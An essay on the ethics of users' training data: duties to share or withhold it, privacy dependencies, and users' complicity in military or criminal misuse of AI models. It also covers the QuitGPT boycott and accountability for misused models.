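Users who can choose whether their data trains an AI model may have a duty to choose one way or the other. If the training helps to build something that saves lives, perhaps everyone who can spare the data should share it. If it exposes other people, or helps an army to fight an unjust war, perhaps they should withhold it. Either duty would be moral, not legal, and would apply before any harm happened, so it is separate from the question of who deserves blame afterwards.

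### The data free-rider problem

In *A Moral Duty to Share Data?*, Danaher (2019) considers a complaint he heard from AI enthusiasts that strict data protection could deprive AI of the data it learns from. He doubts that this is happening, but asks whether people would have a civic duty to share their data if it were, much as some think they have a duty to vote.

The obstacle is what he calls the data free-rider problem. A free rider enjoys a shared benefit without contributing to it. The argument runs:

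1. If an AI system needs data from a great many people, one person's data makes a negligible difference to it.
2. Sharing has some moral cost for that person, such as lost privacy.
3. So it is rational and morally acceptable for any one person to refuse.

Vaccination raises the same difficulty. A population typically reaches herd immunity when 90–95% of people are immune, which makes it hard for a disease to spread, and one more vaccination hardly changes that rate. Giubilini, Douglas and Savulescu (2018), in *The moral obligation to be vaccinated*, argue that each person should still get vaccinated, and Danaher asks whether their arguments apply to data.

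One argument starts from a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Many wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and as many people each have a pint of water. If they pour their pints into a cart that shares the water equally among the men, each pint gives each man perhaps one extra drop. Parfit thought it clear that everyone should pour. But if one donor is thirsty too, she could drink her pint and no wounded man would notice. Giubilini and colleagues reply that if each pint went to one particular man, keeping it would leave him with nothing, and they doubt that the method of delivery matters morally. They also think vaccination resembles direct delivery. If each unvaccinated person has a 0.1% chance of infecting someone, about one in a thousand will do so, and it could be any of them.

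Another argument uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which judges conduct by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People at risk of infection can reasonably ask others to accept a safe injection. The last argument extends the duty of easy rescue, which is the duty to help someone in serious trouble when doing so takes little sacrifice. No individual can create herd immunity, so this duty falls on the group, and fairness requires each member to carry a share of the small burden.

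Giubilini and colleagues reject the more familiar question "What if everybody did that?" because someone can describe her act as refusing when enough others have already accepted, and nothing bad would follow if everybody did that. A user who opts out of training could give the same answer.

Danaher concludes that all three arguments work only if the collective benefit is real and significant and the burden on each contributor is low. He thinks the utilitarian argument, which aims at the greatest total benefit, also works only if refusing to contribute creates a small risk of serious harm to someone else.

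That last condition seems too strict. Suppose a service has 100 million users, and every tenfold increase in contributors makes it worth $1 a year more to each user. If 10 million people already contribute, one more person adds about four millionths of a cent per user. Nobody could detect that, but across all users it comes to about $4.30. If she values the privacy she would lose at 50 cents, a utilitarian should tell her to share. If 100 million people already contribute, she adds only about 43 cents in total, so by the same reasoning she may refuse. The free-rider argument therefore fails while a model is short of data and works once it has plenty. Google's face recognition model had plenty, since it gained only about a percentage point from its last tenfold increase in photos.

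### Whether the benefit needs everyone's data

In 2019 Danaher could not name one proven benefit of AI comparable to that of vaccines. He thought the evidence in medicine was unsettled and that it was too early to judge self-driving cars. It is no longer too early to judge the cars. In November 2026 Fortune reported Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Coding agents also now often finish work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

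Danaher also required that the benefit depend on mass data collection, and his doubt that it does has held up better. Waymo's cars record their own journeys, Anthropic once trained only on the chats of consumers who agreed, and Google's heart disease model relied on UK Biobank's volunteers. These cases show that AI can be very useful without a duty on everyone to contribute, though more data might have improved some of the systems.

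Vaccination also differs from sharing data because nobody can sell herd immunity or shut people out of it. Giubilini and colleagues stress that it protects even those who refuse the vaccine. A company can charge for its model and cut off anyone who doesn't pay, so a subscriber who switches off training is hardly a free rider. The argument for sharing is stronger when the result is free to everyone, as with a public medical tool.

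Danaher says that the personal harm from sharing data varies. The same health data could improve a diagnosis or help an insurer to refuse cover. He suggests that users don't seem very bothered, since they share so freely. But their sharing is weak evidence of this, because most regular chatbot users in the British survey did not know that companies could train on their data.

Danaher knew of no case in which one person's refusal to share data endangered someone else, but there may be a narrow one. If a chatbot gives a man a dangerous dose for a common medicine, his report could lead the company to fix the error before it harms the next person who asks. Reporting it is closer to giving one person substantial help than to adding a tiny amount to a benefit spread across many people. This supports a duty to report the error, which takes a minute, but not a duty to hand over years of chats.

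### How military and criminal uses change the sum

A vaccine given to a child can't later help a burglar. A model trained on a programmer's work might. Let *B* be the total benefit that everyone's data brings, *H* the total harm from bad military, policing or criminal uses, *e* the tiny fraction of both that is due to one person, and *c* her own cost. Sharing then does more good than harm if

*e* × (*B* − *H*) > *c*.

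If one user's data has only a small effect, *e*, the benefit *B* and the harm *H* shrink by the same proportion. Anyone who argues that her data contributes to safer software must therefore accept that it also contributes to more effective break-ins. If *H* is larger than *B*, the argument for a duty to share instead gives her a reason to refuse, even if refusing leaves her slightly worse off.

*H* is hard to estimate because models that can break into networks can also help defend them, and people disagree about which military uses count as harm. A user who can't tell whether the whole sum is positive has no clear duty to share.

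Contractualism gives a similar result. People who might live under a hostile army's drones could reasonably reject a principle that requires everyone to supply training data with no limit on who buys the model. They would have much less reason to reject one that covered only medical research, with controls on access. So there may be a duty to contribute to some projects, when the benefit is serious, the project needs people like the contributor, and enforceable limits keep the burden and the risk low. Leaving training switched on in an ordinary commercial chatbot doesn't meet those conditions.

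### Allen's duty to protect one's own privacy

One argument for withholding data is that people can owe it to themselves. Allen (2013), in *An Ethical Duty to Protect One's Own Information Privacy?*, argues that protecting one's own information can be a moral duty as well as a sensible precaution. She draws on Immanuel Kant's idea that people must respect humanity in themselves as well as in others. Careless disclosure can show a lack of self-respect and close off future choices. She adds reasons of utility, such as protecting one's reputation, and of character, such as modesty. She sees nothing wrong with a man with colon cancer telling his co-workers that he is starting treatment. But if he then sends them an unsolicited diary with photographs of his surgical wounds, she thinks he has acted unethically, partly because he compromises his own dignity.

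The philosopher Marcus Singer objected that duties to oneself make no sense. If I owe someone a duty, that person has a claim on me and can waive it. If I owe the duty to myself, I can release myself whenever I like, so it doesn't bind me. Allen replies that not every moral duty works like a legal debt, and that people seem to mean it when they say they owe it to themselves to finish a degree or leave a bad job.

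A libertarian might accept some duties to oneself but insist that privacy is optional. Allen answers that carelessness about one's own data can harm others by supporting weak privacy policies and businesses such as data mining. She admits that this depends on facts she has not established.

In decisions about training data, the effects on other people matter more than self-respect. A programmer who lets a company learn from how she fixes a login page reveals almost nothing intimate, and it would be odd to say she had failed to respect herself. Any reason she has to refuse would come from what the model may do to other people.

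In *Protecting One's Own Privacy in a Big Data Economy* (2016), Allen concedes that a duty to protect one's own privacy can look empty when companies collect data in ways people can neither see nor avoid, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. She therefore treats it partly as a duty to act with others, through politics and consumer campaigns, while still taking the precautions one can. Users might support a law that makes companies ask them before training AI on their data, or join a data strike.

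Campaigns also face the free-rider problem, because one signature on a petition makes as little difference as one chat log. The fairness argument for vaccination can still support a duty to take part if the campaign seeks something that benefits everyone and joining is a small burden. That argument applies better to a campaign for a clear choice about training than to a campaign against all military AI. A supporter of Ukraine's drones and a pacifist can both want to know where their data goes, but neither has a duty to campaign for the other's view of war.

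### Three kinds of privacy dependency

A privacy dependency exists when information one person shares about themselves lets others infer something about a third person. Telling a chatbot about a friend's depression is a simpler case, since the information is already about the friend. *Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2020) divides the ways our privacy depends on other people into three kinds.

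In a *tie-based* dependency, an observer learns about someone through their relatives, friends or other associates. If a woman sends her saliva to a DNA testing company, the police may be able to identify her cousin from DNA left at a crime scene.

A *similarity-based* dependency can exist between people who have no relationship. In an example from *The privacy dependency thesis and self-defense* (Munch and Mainz, 2023), Peter gives his bank a great deal of information in return for a cheaper loan, and then defaults. The bank updates its model, which now predicts that Tom, a man of about the same age and income in the same neighbourhood, will default too. Tom doesn't get his loan, though he may never have met Peter. Training creates this kind of dependency most readily, because a model learns patterns from some people and applies them to others.

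In a *difference-based* dependency, one person's disclosure makes another person stand out. Munch and Mainz describe partners, Ben and Tim, who share a computer. Ben announces on social media which party he supports, so an advertising company can infer that the searches favouring the rival party are Tim's. Refusing to disclose can also make a person stand out. Natalie Ram explains in a review for Jotwell that someone who keeps quiet looks more suspicious when most people disclose.

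Some philosophers conclude that we have a duty not to share data that exposes others. Véliz calls defending privacy a civic duty and argues that people who reveal things about themselves almost always expose other people too. Her examples include American soldiers who gave away the locations of military bases by sharing their running routes with the fitness company Strava. Munch and Mainz quote Mühlhoff, who thinks that people who supply data go "from being rights-holders to duty-bearers". They formulate the idea strictly as the *privacy dependency thesis*, under which you have a duty not to share information about yourself with someone if it would let them infer something about a third person that the third person has a right to keep private.

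Ram reports that Barocas and Levy, by contrast, think people can barely manage their own privacy, so it would be a mistake to make them responsible for everyone else's. They would rather have better policies. Véliz also believes solutions relying on individual control will fail, but she thinks individuals still have a part to play, as they do with climate change.

### The self-defence challenge

Munch and Mainz test the strict thesis by asking what the exposed person may do about it. On a standard account, someone may harm another in self-defence if four conditions hold:

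- The defender faces an unjustified threat.
- There is some ground for putting the defender's interests before the other person's.
- The harm is proportionate to the threat.
- The harm is necessary to stop it.

If the thesis is true, a person who shares such information poses an unjustified threat. Suppose a man is about to send his DNA to a testing company despite his family's pleas. His sister might then be entitled to hack his email or steal the sample from the post. Munch and Mainz find this hard to accept if he needs the test to learn whether he has a lethal disorder that calls for risky treatment. He threatens his sister's genetic privacy, but he has a good reason, so they conclude that the thesis is too strong.

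A defender of the thesis could try to avoid this result, and they consider four ways.

The *liability objection* is that people who share data rarely understand the consequences, so they are blameless and not fair targets. Munch and Mainz answer that some do understand. Many philosophers also allow self-defence against a blameless threat, because it seems fairer for the harm to fall on the person causing the danger than on the victim. Their answer seems right about the DNA test, since most people know that relatives share genes. It is less convincing about Peter, who could not have known that his default would lead the bank to refuse Tom.

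The *causal contribution objection* is that one person's data usually makes a trivial difference. Munch and Mainz reply with a case in which a murderer holds a victim down in a bath. 110 helpers are each paid $20 to pour in a litre of water, and 100 litres are enough to drown him. No single helper is needed, yet the victim may use force against one if that is the only way to escape. They accept that stopping one bank customer won't stop the model, but suggest that Tom might be entitled to act against many customers, just as people may resist an unjust regime without being sure of success.

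This reply is the weakest of the four. The helpers know that they are drowning someone, and stopping 11 of them would save him. Tom would have to stop thousands of customers who mean him no harm, which would be grossly disproportionate to getting a loan, so the standard account of self-defence already forbids it. For the same reason, the thesis doesn't entitle anyone to attack people whose chats help to train a large model, and that worry is no reason to reject it.

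According to the *wrong target objection*, the victim should act against the company that makes the inference. Munch and Mainz largely agree, but they note that a powerful company may be impossible to stop, whereas the sister could easily stop her brother from sharing the data. The *enforcement objection* is that nobody may use force to uphold some real duties, such as the duty to be faithful to a spouse. Munch and Mainz answer that privacy seems different, since a woman in the shower may throw a stone at a stalker if nothing else will stop him from watching her.

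The DNA case shows that the strict thesis can't be right, because it is based only on what a disclosure reveals, not on why the person made it. Most of the thesis would survive if a good enough reason could override the duty, as someone's need for an ambulance can override the duty to keep a promise. A man who needs the test for treatment could then take it, but a man who takes it for fun would still have to consider his sister.

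Munch and Mainz narrow the duty further in a companion paper, *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*. They argue that people can't have duties that depend on facts they have no way of knowing, and a person who shares something can seldom tell what the recipient already knows or can work out from it. Genetic information is an exception because its link to relatives is common knowledge. This leaves a duty not to expose people without good reason in ways one knows about or could easily have known about. Munch and Mainz leave open whether knowingly supplying data for a harmful model could also be wrong as a contribution to someone else's wrongdoing.

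### A face photo, a street scan and a coding session

Suppose a photo app asks Maria whether it may train face recognition on her album, which includes pictures of her sister and her sister's toddler. If the model has already learned from millions of albums, hers would add almost nothing, so she has no duty to share it. If the model often confuses people who look like her, her photos could save someone from a false match, but they could also help the police in a repressive state track the same people, so she may still refuse. She should leave out the family pictures unless her sister agrees for herself and the child, because they involve other people and leaving them out is easy for her. Her selfies might also contribute to a model that exposes a stranger, since researchers have reported predicting people's sexual orientation from photos of their faces. But she can't know whether they will,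 and that possibility alone doesn't oblige her to withhold them.

A game company then asks her to film a statue. The film would help delivery robots find their way, which is not a rescue, so she has no duty to make it. The privacy dependency thesis gives her no duty to refuse either, because a statue has no privacy. If she objects to the scan, she objects to how a positioning model could be used in a war, and her duty depends on what she can know. If the company sells openly to armies and she believes that one of them is fighting an unjust war, she has a good reason to refuse, and she would lose only a few in-game items. Filming inside a flat that she shares, or filming the fence of a military base, would be wrong for simpler reasons.

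A programmer's coding session is harder to judge because the same skills are used to repair software and to break into it. If she is building an ordinary login page, training on her session would improve a model's ability to do either only a little, and she may leave training on or switch it off. Suppose instead that she has found a serious flaw in software that hospitals use, and no repair is available yet. A model trained on her session might reveal the flaw to an attacker. The chance is probably tiny, but the risk is specific to her session and the harm to patients could be serious. An assistant such as Claude lets her switch off training without giving anything up, so she should do that before she starts. If the code belongs to her employer, she may also have promised to keep it confidential.

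## Whether users share responsibility for later misuse

Suppose the programmer leaves training on while she builds her login page, and a year later a criminal uses the finished model to break into a hospital's network. Calling her "partly responsible" could mean at least five things.

Ana lends her van to a colleague who says he is moving house, and he uses it to rob a warehouse. Ana helped to *cause* the robbery, because he needed the van to carry the goods away. She is *to blame* only if she did something wrong, such as ignoring the crowbars on the passenger seat. If he told her his plan and she gave him the keys anyway, she is *complicit*, because she wrongly contributed to his wrong. *Liability* is an obligation to pay or to accept punishment, and the law sometimes places it on people who did nothing wrong. In some American states, a car's owner has to pay for a crash that a borrower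 causes. If thieves keep borrowing vans in Ana's town, she and the other owners can *take responsibility for the future* by agreeing on checks, even if none of them is to blame for the earlier robberies.

The programmer is unlikely to face criminal liability, because courts generally treat someone as an accomplice only if they knew about the crime, and often only if they meant to help. It is harder to say whether she is morally to blame or complicit, and whether she ought to do something now.

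### The argument for blame

The argument that she is to blame goes like this:

1. The contributor's data helped to build the capability that someone misused.
2. She could have known that this misuse was likely.
3. She was free to refuse.
4. Anyone who helps to build a capability, could have known its likely misuse and was free to refuse shares the blame for that misuse.
5. So the contributor shares the blame.

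Plenty of people fit one or two of the first three premises, but the argument only applies to someone who fits all three.

### Whether one scan makes a difference

The ethicist Jeroen van den Hoven said that Pokémon Go players had contributed to military applications "perhaps minimally but still effectively", according to NL Times.

Suppose ten million players each supply one scan to a positioning model, which becomes good enough to guide an aggressor's drones once it has been trained on enough scans. Nobody knows how many that is. If every number from one to ten million is equally likely, there is a one in ten million chance that the model needed all of them, in which case any single player could have kept it below the threshold by refusing. If crossing the threshold leads to 1,000 wrongful deaths, the expected harm from one scan is 1,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.0001 deaths. That is like taking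 a one in 10,000 chance of killing a stranger, which nobody should do for a few in-game items.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan reasoned in a similar way about meat in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). If a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever he has sold 25, most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. On average, each purchase leads to one chicken's death. The philosopher Mark Budolfson replied that real supply chains have slack. Shops throw away unsold meat and farms plan for rough levels of demand, so the chance that one purchase changes anything is far smaller than one in 25.

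AI training can also absorb the loss of one contribution. In late 2024 Niantic was receiving about a million scans a week, or one every 0.6 seconds. Without one player's scan, it would have reached any given total 0.6 seconds later. If the 1,000 deaths are spread evenly over ten years of use, that delay prevents about two millionths of a death, a fiftieth of the earlier figure. Even that may be too high, because a developer with more scans than it needs would lose nothing.

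Some developers can spare much less data. Facebook's face recognition model got far worse when its researchers trained it on a tenth of the photos, and a scan of a street that only one player has visited may be the developer's only ground-level view of it. The first premise is therefore weak for most people who supply a common kind of data, but stronger for the few who supply a rare kind.

*When AI Moves Downstream*, by Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, discusses interviews with developers of open-source software for making deepfakes, or fake videos of real people. Some of these developers, whose role is much bigger than a user's, considered their own work insignificant because someone else would have done it. Grodzinsky and colleagues reject this excuse, since developers can anticipate how others might use their software and reduce the risks before releasing it. The excuse is more reasonable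 for a user, who has no say in what the software does or who gets it.

If each of the ten million players can truthfully say that the model would have worked without her scan, it seems that none of them helped to build it. Derek Parfit challenges that kind of excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with his case of the harmless torturers. At first, each of a thousand torturers turns the dial on his own victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the effect of any one turn, but by the end he is in agony. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the dial once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that the torturers still act wrongly, because an act can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together harm people.

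Parfit's conclusion is hard to resist in his own case, where the torturers know what the button does and it does nothing else. Suppose instead that the button lights a lamp in a park, and that the electricity company secretly sells some of the current to a torturer. The residents who press it are part of a harmful set of acts, but condemning them along with Parfit's torturers would be absurd. A resident who finds out and keeps pressing because she likes a bright park is much harder to excuse. A contribution's small size is therefore not enough to excuse it, and much depends on what the contributor knew.

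### Maven, Clarifai and a player who keeps scanning

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme, begun in 2017, that used AI to find objects in drone video. That October, Google sent satellite images for the project to a company called CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight. Its online workers marked buildings, trees and other objects so that Google's system could learn to tell them apart. The Intercept reported in 2019 that the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed this and said that most customers stayed anonymous. Workers were usually given a reason for a task, such as helping machines to recognise a product.

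These labellers contributed much more directly to a military system than any Pokémon Go player did, since their labels were made for it. But they were not to blame, because nobody had told them what the labels were for. Mapmakers also want satellite images labelled, and Figure Eight supplied labels for driverless cars too, so even a suspicious worker could have assumed the task was civilian. The labellers may also have had little freedom to turn down odd-looking tasks, since such sites pay as little as $1 an hour and many of Figure Eight's workers lived in countries such as Venezuela and Indonesia.

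When Google's employees found out about Maven, thousands demanded that the company stop working on it, several resigned, and Google did not renew the contract. The sociologist Juliet Schor told The Intercept that workers should have a right to know what they are working on, especially when it is morally or politically controversial. The labellers could not have protested as Google's employees did, because they did not know their work was for Maven.

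It is less clear what the staff knew at Clarifai, an image recognition company that also worked on Maven. According to KQED's *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons* (2019), the project team at first worked in a windowless room with its glass doors covered. Clarifai's chief executive, Matt Zeiler, says he briefed everyone before they wrote any code. One employee on the project said that many people in the room were not entirely clear what the technology was for. Later, the team received an email that briefly mentioned Project Maven.

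If the employee is right, the team still had more clues than the labellers did. Covered doors and a secret government contract are good reasons to ask questions, and an engineer can usually ask a manager or look for another job. Someone who avoids finding out can't fairly plead ignorance afterwards.

In January 2019 Liz O'Sullivan, who explained Clarifai's products to its customers, sent Zeiler and the whole staff a letter asking who the company was selling to and whether it would check how they used the technology. A week later Zeiler told a staff meeting that the technology would probably end up in weapons, including autonomous ones, and O'Sullivan resigned the next day. Zeiler argued that more accurate weapons would protect soldiers and reduce civilian deaths. An engineer who stayed because she found that argument convincing may have been mistaken, but she still cared about the people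 the weapons might hit.

Pokémon Go players could learn about military uses only gradually. Nothing in the game suggested them when scanning began. In November 2024 Brian McClendon, then Niantic's head of engineering, told an audience that he could "definitely see" governments and militaries buying its model, according to 404 Media's *Pokémon Go Data 'Adding Amplitude to War Is Obviously an Issue'*. The partnership with Vantor followed in December 2025, but most people learned of it only from the Dutch reports of June 2026. Floris De Hingh, who had scanned his apartment, called the news "tragic".

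A hypothetical player who read those reports and wanted to keep scanning would need another game, because Mein-MMO's *Pokémon GO quietly removes an annoying feature in the game* reports that the scanning tasks have gone. Suppose this other game offers similar rewards and its maker openly sells to the same kinds of customers. The game designer Adrian Hon advises players to stop scanning, and perhaps to switch to smaller games, whose makers are less likely to sell data. The player knows this and believes that one of the armies buying the model is fighting an unjust war, but he still films a fountain to get some items. He easily meets the second and third premises, and he meets the first as well as anyone whose scan is one among millions.

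### Freedom and good reasons

Some contributors had no real way to refuse. Amazon's drivers had to accept Netradyne's cameras to get the job, and the toddler whose uncle posted reunion photos on Flickr had no choice at all. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that people can buy fewer cheap clothes without much hardship, but can hardly avoid AI in many areas of life. That is true of using AI, but ChatGPT and Claude users who know about the training setting can turn it off without giving anything up.

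The fourth premise also needs changing, even for someone who is free and well informed. A locksmith who teaches evening classes can be fairly sure that one of his thousands of students will eventually burgle a house. He could refuse to teach, but most people wouldn't blame him for the burglary, because the skill is useful and he can't tell which student will misuse it. But he should refuse if a student asks for help opening the lock of a neighbour who is on holiday.

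The fourth premise should therefore apply only to people without a good enough reason to contribute. The programmer resembles the locksmith. She may know that a model trained on coding sessions could help a criminal, but the same model helps others repair software, and she knows nothing about this criminal or this hospital, so she isn't to blame for the break-in. The player who keeps scanning knows more about the likely misuse and has only a trivial reason to help. His scan may benefit other people, for instance by improving delivery robots, but he has to weigh that benefit against a war he believes is unjust.

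### Intentions and degrees of complicity

Even if a user acts wrongly, it is not obvious that he is complicit in what the army does. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz takes the 1945 bombing of Dresden as one of his main cases. So many planes took part that leaving out any one would have made almost no difference to the fire. Kutz argues that each airman is still accountable for what they did together, because he intentionally did his part in a joint act, whatever difference that part made.

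Most contributors do not intend to take part in a war. Someone who scans a fountain means to play a game and perhaps to improve a map. Kutz allows for a weaker kind of accountability when people cause harm without a shared plan, as with pollution. But his principle has the odd result that a player who scans a useless wall because he wants the aggressor to win is more complicit than one who supplies a thousand excellent scans without caring about the war.

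*On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by the doctor Chiara Lepora and the political philosopher Robert Goodin, treats complicity as a matter of degree. Someone can be complicit by knowingly contributing to a wrong, even if they don't want it to happen. One of the book's cases is the aid agencies in the Rwandan refugee camps of 1994. People who had taken part in the genocide controlled some of the food there, so the agencies could not feed the refugees without also helping the killers. Lepora and Goodin accept that such a contribution can still be the right choice overall.

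In simplified form, their measure of blame for a complicit act is

*R* × (*B* × *C* + *S*).

*R* is how responsible the person is for their own contribution, which depends on whether they acted freely and knew what they were doing. *B* is how bad the main wrong is, *C* is how much the contribution mattered, and *S* is how far the person shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Nobody can measure these factors precisely, so the formula is a guide to how they combine.

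Suppose each variable runs from 0 to 1. The scores here are invented. A Maven labeller might have *C* = 0.01, which is large for one person, but *R* = 0 because they didn't know, so the result is zero. The player who keeps scanning might have *R* = 0.8, *B* = 1, *C* = 0.000001 and *S* = 0, which gives 0.0000008. If he scans because he wants the aggressor to win, *S* might be 0.5, and the result would rise to about 0.4.

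The near-zero result seems right as a measure of the indifferent player's share in the killings. But he believes that the war is unjust and is still willing to help for a few items, and he deserves criticism for that attitude whatever his fraction of the 1,000 deaths.

### Responsibility without blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that looking for culprits was often the wrong place to start. Buddeberg explains that Young developed her *social connection model* from the case of workers in exploitative factories, where owners can blame competition, officials can blame poverty, and shoppers can say they didn't know. Young still wanted to blame those who deserve it, but she added another kind of responsibility. Everyone who takes part in an unjust system shares it, and they can meet it only by joining others to change the system. Even the victims have some, because they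 know the injustice best and have the most reason to fight it, but people with more power have more to do.

This model fits the market in users' data better than it fits the hospital break-in, which has an obvious culprit. Many people and companies, acting within accepted rules, together produce models whose military customers the users never hear about. A user who discovers this can have a reason to press for change without feeling guilty. But Martha Nussbaum objected, in her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), that a responsibility that never leads to blame is too easy to ignore. If someone knows what she should do and does nothing for ten years, it seems fair to criticise her for that.

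Mühlhoff calls users "involuntarily complicit", but in his chapter on collective responsibility he denies that any single user is morally responsible for the predictive models that companies build from everyone's data. Drawing on Young, he describes users as a series, people who behave alike without a common aim, like strangers at a bus stop. Their shared behaviour makes the models possible, and he argues that they should respond together, mainly by demanding strict regulation.

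He also argues that users' behaviour enables the models as a whole and can't be divided into small individual contributions. That is partly right, since a scan that improves a small model may add nothing to a large one. But each training example changes the weights a little, so a user can't say that her data did nothing just because many other people contributed too. The simpler reason most users are blameless is that they didn't know how their data would be used.

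Mühlhoff sometimes seems to imply that users are at fault whether or not they are aware of the harm. He describes their behaviour as careless and reckless, words that normally imply fault, and compares it with racism, which doesn't require awareness. People can do harm without noticing, but whether they are to blame depends on whether they should have noticed. If complicity means contributing wrongfully, a person who could neither have known nor refused is not complicit. Mühlhoff's case for collective action doesn't depend on calling users complicit.

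Grodzinsky and colleagues discuss another idea, which the philosopher Goetze calls *moral entanglement*. A developer whose software leads to harm may feel ashamed and accountable without being to blame, as parents may over something their child did. This describes De Hingh's reaction well. He contributed much less directly than a developer does, but he did film his own apartment, so it makes sense that the news troubles him more than it troubles someone who never played.

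The views have different implications for different contributors:

| View | Did not know | Knew and could refuse | Could not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit | Part of a harmful set of acts, but excused | Can act wrongly even if the data adds nothing noticeable | Excused |
| Kutz | Not complicit | Complicit if they mean to take part in the wrong; otherwise weaker accountability at most | Not complicit if they never chose to take part |
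| Lepora and Goodin | No blame, unless they should have known | Usually very little blame, but much more if they share the wrongdoer's aim | Little or none |
| Young | Shares responsibility for changing the system | The same, and more with more power | The same, as far as their power allows |
| Mühlhoff | An "unwitting accomplice" who should join in collective action | No individual blame for the models; should join in collective action | The same; even people who avoid the services share this responsibility |

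### Whether blaming users shields companies

Discussing users' responsibility may benefit AI companies. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that public debate has limited room, so moral criticism of individuals tends to crowd out demands for regulation. They cite research on climate change, where stories about personal choices and stories about political systems often displace each other. They also mention critics who attacked the climate activist Greta Thunberg for using plastic bottles.

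Their examples mostly involve people using AI, for instance to write essays, but the worry also applies to training. A company could point to its opt-out switch and say that anyone who objected to military customers could have used it. That would be a poor defence if the screen with the switch never mentioned those customers.

Maitra and colleagues' argument is about the effects of blaming users, which is a separate question from whether users deserve blame, and they don't claim that users have no responsibility. One party's fault also doesn't reduce another's, so even if the player who keeps scanning acts badly, the company that sells the model to an aggressor is no less at fault. But journalists and lawmakers have limited time, and they would do better to spend it on the company.

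### The QuitGPT boycott

A 2026 boycott of ChatGPT suggests that asking people to change their own behaviour can go along with political action. After OpenAI agreed in late February to supply models for the US military's classified networks, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT. By 2 March it said that more than 1.5 million people had taken action (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*), by cancelling subscriptions, sharing messages or signing up on its website. The campaign objected to what the Pentagon might do with the models, such as mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its published statement did not mention training data.

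Independent figures show a real but small reaction to the Pentagon contract. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links the contract to Claude's rise to the top of Apple's American App Store, ahead of ChatGPT. But ChatGPT's daily American users were only 2% below the previous week's level, and its worldwide users rose by 3% on the Monday.

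QuitGPT later raised its count to 2.5 million, again including people who had only pledged or shared. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* compared this with ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users. Even if all 2.5 million had left, that would have been less than 0.3% of users, far too few to leave OpenAI short of training data. Cancelling a subscription doesn't necessarily withhold data either, since someone who moves to the free version and leaves training on still contributes. The boycott probably affected OpenAI's reputation most.

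The campaign was still running in June, when Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, reported wider worries about OpenAI's power. The campaign's organisers have since turned to election spending by a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, among others, and have persuaded more than 50 groups to ask politicians to refuse its money. On QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* page, they describe the original boycott as a protest against political corruption. Someone who deleted the app might therefore have been objecting to military contracts, political donations or both. Whatever users' reasons for leaving, the organisers have moved from asking individuals to quit ChatGPT to seeking political change, which is close to what Young had in mind.

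The boycott did not keep ChatGPT out of the military. In September, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the Defense Department was adding ChatGPT and Grok to an AI platform that already offered Gemini. QuitGPT had recommended Gemini as an alternative, so some people who left ChatGPT in protest had switched to another Pentagon supplier.

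## Who can be held to account for a misused model

Many researchers use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, under which an actor is accountable when it must explain and justify its conduct to a *forum* that can question it, judge it and perhaps penalise it. The forum may be a court, a regulator, a parliamentary committee or even a journalist. People who left ChatGPT over the Pentagon contract may have cost OpenAI some money, but they did not hold it accountable in this sense, because OpenAI did not have to explain itself to them. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) add that any such arrangement must settle who is accountable, for what, to whom, and what the actor then has to do.

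Blame is narrower than accountability. The philosopher Joel Feinberg holds that people are to blame for a harm if their faulty conduct caused it. An actor can be accountable without being at fault, for instance because it has the money to compensate victims or because nobody else can explain what happened. If a criminal uses a coding model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital's director may have to answer to patients even if the security was good. Cooper and colleagues think that whoever is to blame for a harm should almost always be accountable for it, and that the people harmed, or their representatives, should almost always have a place in the forum, the group to which the actor must answer.

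A programmer whose sessions helped to train the model usually isn't to blame for the break-in. She would also be a poor choice of actor to hold accountable, because she can't explain how the model works or who bought it. She has a better claim to a place in the forum that the company answers to, because the company used her data. Companies may prefer to make her the accountable actor instead. Cooper and colleagues warn that when users help to build a system, it becomes possible to shift blame for its harms onto them.

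### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say which of them is responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in 1996. Different teams and outside suppliers write parts of a program, and the program also depends on other software and on hardware. When it injures someone, the person nearest the accident is often not the one who made the decision that led to it.

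Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues argue that machine learning worsens the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. One group chooses the data and defines the task, another picks a type of model, others train many versions and select the best, and someone else monitors it in use. Developers also build on other companies' models, so a single component may be the work of many people. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Composer helped a criminal, Moonshot could point to Cursor's further training, and Cursor could say that Kimi already had the ability. An outsider would struggle to check either claim.

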